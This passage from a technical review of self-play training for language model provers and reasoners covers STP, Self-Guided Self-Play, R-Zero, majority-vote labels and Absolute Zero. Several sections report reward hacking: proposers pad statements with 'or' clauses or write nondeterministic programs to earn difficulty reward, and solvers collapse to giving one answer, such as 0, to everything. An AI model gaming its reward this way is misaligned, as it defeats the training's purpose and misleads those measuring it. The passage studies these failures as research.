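Finally, STP gives more weight to statements that resemble the unproved ones in the dataset. Without this, a proposer that found one rewarding kind of algebra problem could end up writing only that kind.

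After 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook. The previous best was 13.2%, but it came from a different model. Expert iteration starting from STP's own base model is a better comparison, and it also progressed more slowly than STP. STP also did better on miniF2F, a test of high-school-level mathematics, where it reached 65.0% at pass@3200, while a version of the same base model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reached 54.9%.

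LeanWorkbook itself also limits the share of statements a solver can prove. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand and judged only 7 provable. If that sample is typical, even a perfect solver could prove only about 54% of the dataset (with a 95% confidence interval of 38.7% to 68.5%).

### Adding a guide

Bailey and colleagues, who include both of STP's authors, argue that self-play still plateaus because proposers learn to write artificially complex tasks. In their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, the proposer starts from a target the solver has not yet proved, rather than from a theorem it has already proved, as in STP. A model called the guide judges each new statement, replacing STP's fixed rule about length. All three models start from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2, but the guide does not change during self-play.

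The guide compares each new statement with its target and rates its relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also sets redundancy to 1 if the statement has unnecessary premises and to 0 if it doesn't. Then

guide score = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

A complexity rating of 3 or 4 makes the score zero, whatever the other ratings are. The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward, 1 − *s*, multiplied by this score and rescaled within the batch.

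Suppose the solver proves a tangled statement in one of eight attempts and a cleaner one in four of eight. The tangled statement earns more for difficulty alone, 0.875 against 0.5. But the difficulty reward is multiplied by the guide's score. If the guide rates the tangled statement 2 for relevance and 2 for complexity and finds a redundant premise, its score is 2 and the product is 1.75. A clean statement with relevance 4, complexity 0 and no redundancy scores 7, for a product of 3.5. The proposer then earns more for the clean statement, unless it is among the easiest 30% of the batch, which earn nothing.

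The guide's standards came from people. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the statements it produced, and revised the guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. Before the loop started, they also had to train the guide on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini, because the base model followed the required output format only 55% of the time. They expect that self-play will reach the hardest problems only if the guide also learns, since the kind of statement that helps will change.

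The main test ran self-play for 200 rounds on the 3,323 Lean targets, much longer than earlier self-play experiments. The baseline was the best of three reinforcement learning methods, each with a tuned learning rate. Self-play passed the baseline's fitted ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. This is better evidence than the 7% gap between the two fitted ceilings, which compares two extrapolations.

The baseline never solved 1,346 of the targets, and self-play eventually solved nearly 10% of these, or about 130. This comparison favours self-play, partly because self-play had 8 million generations and the baseline had 4 million. It also includes only problems the baseline failed, which guarantees the baseline a score of zero, when even a second run of it would probably solve a few of them. But self-play made steady progress on this group from the beginning, so the extra generations can't account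 for all of the difference.

All of these figures count problems that the system was training on. A related method provides some evidence on held-out problems. *GAR* (Wang et al., 2026) trained a problem generator jointly with the same 7-billion-parameter prover, and the prover's pass@32 on ProofNet, a set of college-level theorems, rose from 22.6% to 25.8%.

The curve fitted to Self-Guided Self-Play's results levels off at 67.1% of the targets solved. If the fit is right, about 1,090 targets would stay unsolved however long the system ran. Some of these may be impossible to prove because of translation errors that the filtering missed, so the fit doesn't show how much of the limit comes from the method.

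### What happens without each part

Bailey and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | Proposer sees an unsolved target | Proposer trains | Guide | Result on the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | Yes | No | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than with no guide, better than reinforcement learning alone |
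| Unconditioned proposer | No | Yes | No | No better than reinforcement learning alone |

Without the guide, the proposer increasingly wrote statements whose conclusions joined many clauses with "or". Over 80% of its statements eventually had such conclusions, compared with under 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the targets' average length. Because a statement of the form "A or B or C" is true if any one clause is true, adding clauses can make it long and confusing for the solver without making the mathematics deeper. The proposer produced far more statements the solver could train on than with the guide, but the solver proved fewer targets.

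The damage was smaller than the drift suggests. The two fitted ceilings differ by 1.6 percentage points, but each estimate has an uncertainty of about 1.1%, and the difference is more uncertain than either one. The guide's effect on the ceiling could therefore be close to zero. The full system was ahead throughout training, though, so the guide probably helped somewhat. Even without the guide, the solver did much better than with reinforcement learning alone.

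Showing the proposer an unsolved target mattered much more. The main difference between the unconditioned proposer and the one with no guide is that the unconditioned proposer receives a general request for an interesting theorem instead of a target. It learned to write many statements of suitable difficulty, but practicing on them didn't help the solver prove any more targets than the baseline, so suitable difficulty alone wasn't enough to make a task useful for proving the targets.

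The frozen proposer could not drift, but the solver soon mastered the range of statements the proposer wrote, leaving fewer suitable for training each round. Once none are left, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. A proposer therefore has to keep changing to remain useful, but changing in response to its reward also allows it to degenerate.

There is also some evidence that the new statements worked as stepping stones. Among the last 300 targets that the full system solved, the solver trained on a target's related statements increasingly often as it came closer to proving the target. This pattern is expected if the statements helped, but also if the solver was improving at that kind of mathematics for some other reason, since both the target and its simpler relatives would then become easier.

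### When the solver stops exploring

The proposer can also stall because of the solver. The proposer earns reward for tasks that the solver solves on some attempts and fails on others, which happens often when the solver's answers vary. If each of eight attempts has an independent 50% chance of success, they will all succeed or all fail less than 1% of the time. After an entropy collapse, the attempts almost always have the same outcome, so the proposer earns hardly any reward.

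When CISPO caused such a collapse in Bailey and colleagues' system, the fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without a proposer. The guide ran throughout but could not help, because its score was multiplied by a difficulty reward of zero.

Bailey and colleagues' preferred solver update kept the answers varied. The new statements seem to have helped, since variety declined when the same update ran on the targets alone. So a proposer that has not degraded may help keep the solver exploring, which in turn gives the proposer a reward to learn from. They think CISPO could still work with an added reward for variety or a penalty for moving away from the base model, but they did not test this.

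### Repetition and lost variety

A proposer's tasks can each be good and still teach little because they are all alike. Chen and Li (2026) model this problem mathematically in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two of them if every solver of a given type would prove both at nearly the same rate. They assume that, for any finite group of theorems, at least a fixed share of its links lead outside the group. Under this and some further assumptions, a proposer that moves at random between linked theorems lets the number of provable theorems grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

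The proof does not show that any real model and body of mathematics meet these assumptions. Even if they hold, the growth could consist of increasingly elaborate arithmetic problems. Chen and Li therefore suggest counting the theorems within a few links of something the solver can prove. If two solvers each prove six theorems, but one solver's theorems are all in a single cluster while the other's are spread over two, the second has more new theorems within reach. Chen and Li suggest a proposer that chooses its next theorems to increase this spread.

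To discourage repetition, R-Zero penalizes questions that are worded like others in the same batch. If 4 of 16 questions are near copies, each gets a penalty of 4/16, multiplied by a fixed weight. The proposer can avoid the penalty by changing a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels, or by reusing a question from an earlier round. When Li and colleagues trained R-Zero, the penalty fell, but the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%.

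To discourage repetition, R-Diverse keeps a memory of questions from all rounds. A coding model turns each question into a short program with neutral variable names, and a second model measures how similar the programs are. The proposer loses reward if a new question is too close to any one earlier question or to the earlier questions on average. The memory also supplies 30% of the solver's practice questions, so that the solver retains old skills.

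With Qwen3-4B, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five, whereas R-Zero declined after its third round. Removing both the memory-based penalty and the rehearsal of old questions lowered the score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing the wording of questions lowered it by 2.1. The questions also became somewhat harder, with the base model's success rate falling from 47.5% on first-round questions to 39.0% on fifth-round questions.

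R-Diverse reduced repetition but did not eliminate it. At the end, 53% of its new questions still matched an earlier one, according to GPT-4o. The solver trained for only 75 steps over the five rounds, so it is unclear whether the improvement would last through a run as long as Bailey and colleagues'.

Dineen and colleagues tried a simpler remedy called vocabulary dropout. For each batch, they blocked a random 15% or 25% of the tokens the proposer could use, apart from a few needed for formatting. A proposer can't rely on a fixed template if some of its words may be blocked in the next batch. They applied this to R-Zero with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, with three runs of five rounds for each setting.

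Without dropout, most of the loss of variety happened between the first and second rounds. A standard measure of overlapping wording stayed flat throughout, so it didn't reflect this loss. The solver's average agreement with its own majority answer also jumped, from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger model, so most questions had become too easy. The proposer earns no reward for such questions, so the pursuit of reward can't fully explain the change. Training may have contributed by making the solver's answers more consistent. By the last round, only 6.4% of the larger model's questions were of suitable difficulty, compared with 17.6% when dropout blocked a quarter of the tokens.

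The effect on the solver was mixed:

| Average score on six mathematics benchmarks | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero without dropout | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% of tokens blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% of tokens blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The best setting for the larger model made the smaller one worse. Most of the larger model's 4.4-point gain also came from three small sets of competition problems, on which scores varied considerably between runs. For a cleaner test, Dineen and colleagues took the questions from the last round of the 8-billion-parameter runs, kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained new 4-billion-parameter models on them. Models trained on questions written with dropout averaged 41.3 over seven benchmarks, compared with 38.2 for models trained on questions written without it. This suggests that the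 more varied questions were themselves better training material.

A more capable proposer did not solve the problem. Pairing an 8-billion-parameter proposer with a 4-billion-parameter solver gave an average score of 38.8, compared with 38.3 when the proposer was the same size as the solver. Liu and colleagues had found that stronger proposers write data with more learnable information, but any extra information here barely improved the solver. Adding dropout to the unequal pair lowered the score by 1.4 points.

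Dropout also did not fix a more basic problem, which was that many of the proposer's answers were wrong. In these experiments, the proposer supplied an answer with each question, and the solver earned its reward by matching that answer. Without dropout, GPT-4.1-mini judged 81% of the larger proposer's answers correct in the first round and 38% in the fifth. With dropout blocking a quarter of the tokens, it judged 32% correct in the fifth round.

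## Filters, self-made answer labels and training collapse

By the fifth round of Dineen and colleagues' experiment, most of the larger proposer's answers were wrong, according to GPT-4.1-mini, and the solver was rewarded for matching them. A loop that trains on programs can avoid this by running each program to get the right answer, but a mathematics question in ordinary language has no program to run. R-Zero and similar systems therefore use the majority answer among the solver's own attempts as the label, which training treats as the correct answer.

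### What a vote rewards

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the solver gives one of them 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time. If the loop draws enough attempts, the commoner answer wins the vote, and every attempt that gives it earns a reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads when there is a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from the current model. If each round reaches its optimum, then

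new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/*β*)

When *β* is 1, each round multiplies the odds by 2.72, and the solver's accuracy on the task changes as follows:

| The right answer is | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commoner one | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| The rarer one | 40% | 20% | 8% | 3% |

The reward doesn't depend on which answer is right, so the same process produces both rows. In real training, each round moves the majority answer's probability only part of the way to 100%, but He and colleagues prove that it still approaches 100% as long as that answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more probable. With few attempts, chance also affects which answer wins. In a vote of nine, the answer with 60% probability wins only 73% of the time, so about a quarter of the early votes make the other answer more probable. Once the leading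 answer's probability has reached 80%, it wins 98% of the time.

Across a whole set of tasks, the final accuracy in this calculation equals what the base model could have reached by voting, without any training. If 70 tasks in 100 start like the first row and 30 like the second, accuracy rises from 54% to 70%. If the proportions are reversed, it falls from 46% to 30%. On tasks with many possible answers, the right answer can win with far less than half the votes when the mistakes all differ. The calculation leaves out transfer between tasks.

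He et al. tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a similar reward for confident answers. Over 100 passes through each problem, the model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. On the other 22 problems, training only strengthened the model's existing preference.

### R-Zero's gains and its labels

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) built a complete self-play loop on such votes. It starts with two copies of a base model, a proposer (the paper's "challenger") and a solver. In each round, the proposer trains against a frozen solver and then writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The task filter keeps a question only if three to seven of the ten answers match the label, and the solver trains on the remaining questions.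 VentureBeat quoted Huang as calling this a path to AI that surpasses people because it is "no longer limited by the scope of human knowledge or data".

The average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose in every round:

| Base model | Before training | Questions from an untrained proposer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
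| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 |

The two Qwen models made more than three quarters of their gains in the first round. The OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama, gained much less overall. Scores on general reasoning tests also rose, although the training questions were all about mathematics. After one round, Qwen3-4B went from 37.4 to 51.7 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Training on questions from an untrained proposer had already raised its score to 47.6, so I suspect much of the increase came from better answering habits, such as finishing an answer in the expected form.

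Huang, Yu and colleagues then sampled 200 questions from each round and compared the labels with GPT-4o's answers. Assuming GPT-4o is always right, the labels were correct 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. That drop is too large to be sampling error. The design may explain part of it, because the proposer's reward is highest when the solver's answers split evenly, and the filter keeps questions with a split vote, which is where a vote is least reliable. A loop that relies on voting therefore cannot have both questions at the edge of the solver's ability and reliable labels.

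The filter removes some bad questions, since very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous. Removing the filter lowered the mathematics average after one round only from 48.1 to 47.4, but it lowered the average on general tests from 30.4 to 24.3. The filter can't detect a wrong answer that seven of ten attempts share.

The mathematics scores were still rising in the third round, though Qwen3-4B's average over mathematics and three general tests fell from 34.9 to 34.6. In Li and colleagues' longer runs, R-Zero's performance declined after the third round. Huang, Yu and colleagues call the falling accuracy of the labels a potential bottleneck. Li and colleagues found that the questions had also become more repetitive, so wrong labels may not be the only cause of the decline.

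### From agreement to the same answer for everything

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreeing with its own majority answer on problems written by people rather than by a proposer, and tested it on other competition problems. When trained on two of the three problem sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it kept pace at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then got much worse, while the model trained with true answers kept improving.

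After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an odder example from Qwen2.5-3B. The model correctly calculated that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because all the other attempts at those problems also ended in 0.

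The two-answer example can't explain this, because in it the answer that was most common at the start becomes certain, whereas here a new answer takes over on every task. He and colleagues' proof assumes that the same answer keeps winning, so that assumption must have failed here. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can maximize the reward by giving the same answer to everything. Since the same weights produce the answers to all the tasks, learning to do this may be easier than learning to solve hard problems.

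He and colleagues compared five rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence, all with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Accuracy rose and then fell with each reward, but the failures differed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade, but it still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, even when they combined all the settings that had helped.

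Several changes delayed or prevented collapse:

- **Fixed labels.** When Shafayat and colleagues took all the labels from the base model's votes before training, the model stayed stable and did about as well as it had at its peak with updated labels. Updating the labels as the model improved had therefore gained little.
- **Easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO kept the model improving over three passes and brought it close to the level reached with true answers on the full set. Picking the problems with the strongest majorities worked, so this doesn't require knowing the answers.
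- **Stopping early.** A labelled sample of 1% of DAPO was enough to find the peak.
- **Few problems.** He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but did with 512 or more.

A small problem set plausibly helps because group-relative updates stop once all attempts at a problem agree. Self-play loops keep producing new problems, so the updates continue, and a habit of giving the same answer everywhere is rewarded on each new problem.

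How soon training collapses also depends on the base model. In He and colleagues' tests, the share of rewards that matched the true answers fell to almost nothing by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% for a related Qwen model that had already been trained on worked solutions. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers.

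But early gains are weak evidence that a model has learned from correct labels. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which almost every initial majority answer was wrong, and its scores on two competition benchmarks still rose. They suggest that sharpening carried over to other problems where the model's preferred answer was right. Learning to present answers properly could also raise scores.

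They see outside checks as the way to keep improving. In a small trial, Qwen3 models judged their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles. The judgements became less accurate around step 200 as the solver began to exploit them, but then recovered, and accuracy on the puzzles kept rising. The trial still relied on a model's judgement, though checking these puzzles is much easier than solving them.

### Filter against reward

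R-Zero changes the questions, the labels and the solver all at once, which makes it hard to tell what causes a collapse. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, varied the rewards and the filter separately. They used one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both proposer and solver, and started it with 32 tasks. The proposer writes a Python program and an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. Each part of the loop comes in two versions:

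- The filter either admits only programs that run and print the same output twice, or admits anything that has the right format.
- The solver's reward is either grounded, which means 1 for matching the real output and 0 otherwise, or a self-consistency reward equal to the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer.
- The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. In the grounded version, success means matching the real output. In the other version, it means matching the output that the proposer wrote down itself.

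They repeated the experiment with a twin task, in a made-up language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Its programs always return a single whole number, so they can't have ambiguous outputs, and the base model can't have seen the language before. The table shows the final accuracy on tasks of the kind the solver trained on:

| Filter | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python (start: 0.14) | Twin task (start: 0.53) |
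|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own answer | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own answer | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own answer | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, a solver that never saw a true answer still reached 0.67 with the filter, while training without it ended near zero even with fully grounded rewards. The filter made the same difference on two other coding tests, in which the model had to find inputs or write programs. Bailey and colleagues' guide is a softer version of such a filter, since it lowers the reward for poor tasks but doesn't exclude them.

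Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. The twin task supports only part of this. On that task, a grounded solver stayed near its starting level without a filter because the language already ruled out ambiguous programs. The gains with the filter were also small for a 150-item test, where each score has a standard error of about 0.04, but the fall to 0.18 is far too large to be noise.

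The self-consistency solver collapsed because it was rewarded for agreement among its attempts, not for accuracy. On Python without the filter, all 16 attempts agreed within about 200 steps, and almost none were right. Full agreement earned the maximum reward, so the reward no longer pushed the solver to change. The solver also collapsed on the twin task, so ambiguous outputs are not necessary for collapse.

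The grounded solver failed only on Python. It failed there because, without the filter, the proposer began writing programs whose output depended on chance or side effects. For example, Python can print a set of three words in any of six orders, and the order can change between runs. Even a solver that interprets such a program correctly will usually miss the recorded output. The proposer gets a higher reward for these programs than for ones with reproducible output, because 1 minus the success rate is high whenever the solver fails, whatever the reason. This explains why the solver would stop learning, but it explains less well why accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero. The solver was probably also learning incorrect patterns from the broken tasks.

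Unexpectedly, among the unfiltered Python runs with a self-consistency solver, the run with the grounded proposer collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a proposer that checks real outputs writes cleaner programs, so the solver can reach agreement faster, and that this fast agreement leads to the collapse.

I'm not convinced by this explanation. The filter makes the tasks even cleaner, yet the same pair of rewards reached 0.67 with the filter on. On the twin task, the run with the grounded proposer also ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. The table gives one score for each combination and doesn't show the spread across repeated runs, so the difference in speed might not appear again if the runs were repeated.

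The filtered runs may also have been too short to show a later collapse. They lasted up to 700 steps, with 8 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task, or about 90,000 solver attempts. Shafayat and colleagues' model made between 200,000 and 300,000 attempts before its performance on DAPO peaked. Its labels deteriorated even though its problems were valid, so a filter that checks only whether tasks are valid may delay this kind of collapse without preventing it.

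### A filter that leaks

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the filter has to be by letting through a fraction *ε* of the programs that failed the check. They used the self-consistency solver and the proposer that relies on its own answers. At *ε* = 0.05, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its real accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the Python test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at *ε* = 0.20 but fell to 0.004 at *ε* = 0.40.

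A broader average over several kinds of test hid this collapse in the skill being trained. At *ε* = 0.40 the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at *ε* = 0.70.

The leak rate is not the same as the share of bad tasks in the pool. If a share *v* of proposals is valid, then before any selection for difficulty

share of bad tasks admitted = *ε*(1 − *v*) / (*v* + *ε*(1 − *v*))

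If a filter accepts 5% of invalid tasks, bad tasks make up about 5% of the pool when half of the proposals are valid, but 31% when only a tenth are. Training changes what the proposer writes, so the pool can become much more contaminated even if the filter's error rate stays the same.

### When usable tasks run out

With a strict filter, the loop stayed stable but eventually stopped improving. In the run with grounded rewards and the filter on, the proposer supplied new tasks and the solver learned quickly until about step 160. The solver then improved more slowly until about step 440, mainly by practising again on tasks already in the pool, and stagnated after that. In the strict runs of the leak experiment, only about 0.7% of the proposer's late output was usable for training.

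Pu and colleagues call this the proposer-capacity ceiling. Most of the lost proposals were unusable because their difficulty didn't suit the current solver, not because they failed the validity check. The proposer had largely stopped finding tasks of suitable difficulty. Dineen and colleagues saw a milder form of this in R-Zero.

Loosening the filter didn't help get more usable tasks. The usable share stayed flat up to *ε* = 0.20 and rose only in runs that had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues also tried a strict filter for 150 steps followed by a leak of 5%. Accuracy kept up with the strict run until step 400, but at step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. They suggest finding new tasks in other ways, such as a better curriculum or occasional tasks from outside the loop.

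That last experiment raises doubt about the exact thresholds. A 5% leak from the beginning had done almost no harm, with a late accuracy of 0.668, yet the same leak did much more damage when it started later. Either a late leak is worse, or single runs vary by as much as 0.2. The three phases describe one 4-billion-parameter model on short programs well, but a flat stretch of fewer than 300 steps can't strictly establish a ceiling. A larger model might also keep finding new tasks for longer, or it might master them faster and run out of them sooner.

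### Why errors may matter more in a loop

Imperfect verifiers seem less harmful in experiments with fixed tasks. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 Python problems and corrupted some of the test results. They selected problems at a set rate and reversed every result for all attempts at those problems. Without corrupted results, the model scored 0.890. The average score stayed within one point of that at error rates of up to 20%, was two points lower at 30%, and dropped clearly only at 40%. These estimates are uncertain, however, and the true effect at 20% could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

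This kind of error is unusually mild. Reversing all the results for a group reverses the sign of every score, so the average update is 1 − 2*p* times the clean one, where *p* is the error rate. At a 20% error rate, the average update is 60% as large and keeps the same direction. Reversing results separately for each attempt seemed to hurt more. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors, though this comes from only two runs. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so mistakes could cancel out over several passes.

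Real judges tend to repeat the same mistakes. When Plesner and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter model predict the test results, the solver's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.704 when a 4-billion-parameter model was the judge.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain mathematically when errors are tolerable. Let *J* be the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, and *p* the probability that the solver answers a given task wrongly. For a group-relative update,

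d*p*/d*t* = −*η* × (*J*/*σ*) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* the spread of the rewards. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is negative, they take over, and if it is zero, training has no direction. Errors that leave *J* positive affect only the speed. With a perfect verifier, *p* eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*², so ten times as much training cuts it a hundredfold. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, *p* shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, and the same training cuts it tenfold. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors, accuracy rose for positive *J* and fell for negative *J*, as the equation predicts.

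Pu and colleagues apply *J* to their filter, which admits all valid programs and a fraction *ε* of the failing ones, so *J* = 1 − *ε*. This is positive for any leak below 100%, yet their loop collapsed at 40%, and they conclude that self-play needs a *J* well above zero. But their *J* describes which tasks are admitted, while Rad and colleagues' *J* describes verdicts on answers. When a majority vote gives the verdicts, they can be as bad as possible even on a valid task. In the two-answer example, if the right answer has a 60% share, the vote accepts all correct answers and no wrong ones, so *J* is 1. If the right answer has a 40% share, the vote accepts all wrong answers and no correct ones, so *J* is −1. The theory of noisy rewards therefore predicts failure on the second task even without any effect from the loop.

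Still, there are good reasons to expect a training loop to amplify errors. Rad and colleagues note that a verifier's error rates may drift if the verifier changes along with the solver, as it does when the solver's own votes serve as the verifier. A solver that has learned a wrong answer also votes for it in the next round, so its mistakes don't cancel out the way they do when researchers draw new errors each round.

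The proposer's reward can make this worse. Suppose the solver gets an easy task right 90% of the time. Under Pu and colleagues' formula, the proposer's reward for that task is 0.1 if the label is correct, but 0.95 if the label is wrong and the solver matches it only 5% of the time. Training on that reward teaches the proposer to write more tasks with wrong labels, whereas the number of wrong labels in a fixed problem set stays the same.

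## Self-play on short programs and the question of new ability

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model as both proposer and solver, using a Python interpreter instead of votes as the verifier. They reported that the model did better on average than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-made problems. The work soon became a test case in a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

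### One program, three tasks

Each task starts from a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest without running any code. The program from the digit task, which adds up the squares of a number's digits, can supply all three kinds of task:

```
def f(n):
    return sum(int(digit)**2 for digit in str(n))
```

- To predict an output ("deduction"), the solver sees the program and the input 17. The right answer is 50.
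- To find an input ("abduction"), it sees the program and the output 50. The proposer's own input was 17, but 55 and 71 are also right.
- To write the program ("induction"), it sees five examples, such as 12 → 5 and 30 → 9, and a hint from the proposer. Its program must also be right on five hidden examples, such as 205 → 29, so a program that just lists the visible answers fails.

For the first two kinds of task, the proposer writes a program and an input. For the third, it receives an earlier program and writes ten inputs and the hint. Python, not the proposer, computes the output for each input. Python also checks the solver's work by comparing a predicted output with the real one, running the program on a suggested input, or running the solver's program on the examples.

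A proposed program enters training only if it runs without errors, uses no forbidden module and returns the same result twice. The forbidden modules include those for random numbers, dates and hashing, which rules out the easiest ways to write a task the solver can only guess at. But a proposer could still write its own scrambling function. The repeat check calls the function twice within one Python run, so it can miss outputs that change only between runs, such as the order of strings in a set.

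Before training, the base model writes a set of simple tasks, starting from one example, a function that returns its input unchanged. After that, each prompt to the proposer includes six earlier tasks and an instruction to write a different one. The update compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task across the whole batch, whereas a group-relative update would compare it with other attempts at the same task.

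### Gains by model and size

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages. The averages for Qwen2.5-14B are calculated here from its individual scores.

| Base model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
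| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.5 → 58.2 | 28.7 → 41.9 | 42.1 → 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the three Coder models that larger models gain more. This holds for mathematics but not for coding, where the gains were 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points. The 14-billion-parameter Coder model also started out worse at mathematics than the 7-billion one. It is unlikely to have known less, so it was probably worse at presenting its answers. Some of its 22.8-point gain may therefore come from learning to present them better. The gains of the two ordinary Qwen2.5 models differed much less by size, at 7.0 and 8.0 points overall.

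The 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off after about 200 steps on tasks like those in training, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving. Pu and colleagues' loop, which used output prediction and the newer Qwen3-4B-Base, stagnated after about 440 steps.

The claim to beat human-made data depends on which models one compares:

| Training after the base model | Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
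|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder-Rule, 22,000 coding problems | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 57,000 mathematics and science problems | Qwen2.5-7B | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 8,500 mathematics problems | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen's own instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |

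Absolute Zero's reported lead of 1.8 points over Open-Reasoner-Zero comes from comparing Absolute Zero on the Coder model with Open-Reasoner-Zero on the ordinary one. When both start from the ordinary model, Open-Reasoner-Zero leads by 1.8 points. On Llama, training on human-made mathematics problems also scored slightly higher than Absolute Zero, 20.5 against 19.2. Absolute Zero led the best coding specialist by only 0.3 points, about what one or two more correct answers on the smallest coding benchmark would add.

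Still, a model that practised only on small Python puzzles it made up itself did about as well at mathematics as one trained on 8,500 mathematics problems. AceCoder-Rule, which started from the same Coder model but trained on human-made coding problems, gained much less in mathematics.

### What contributed and what failed

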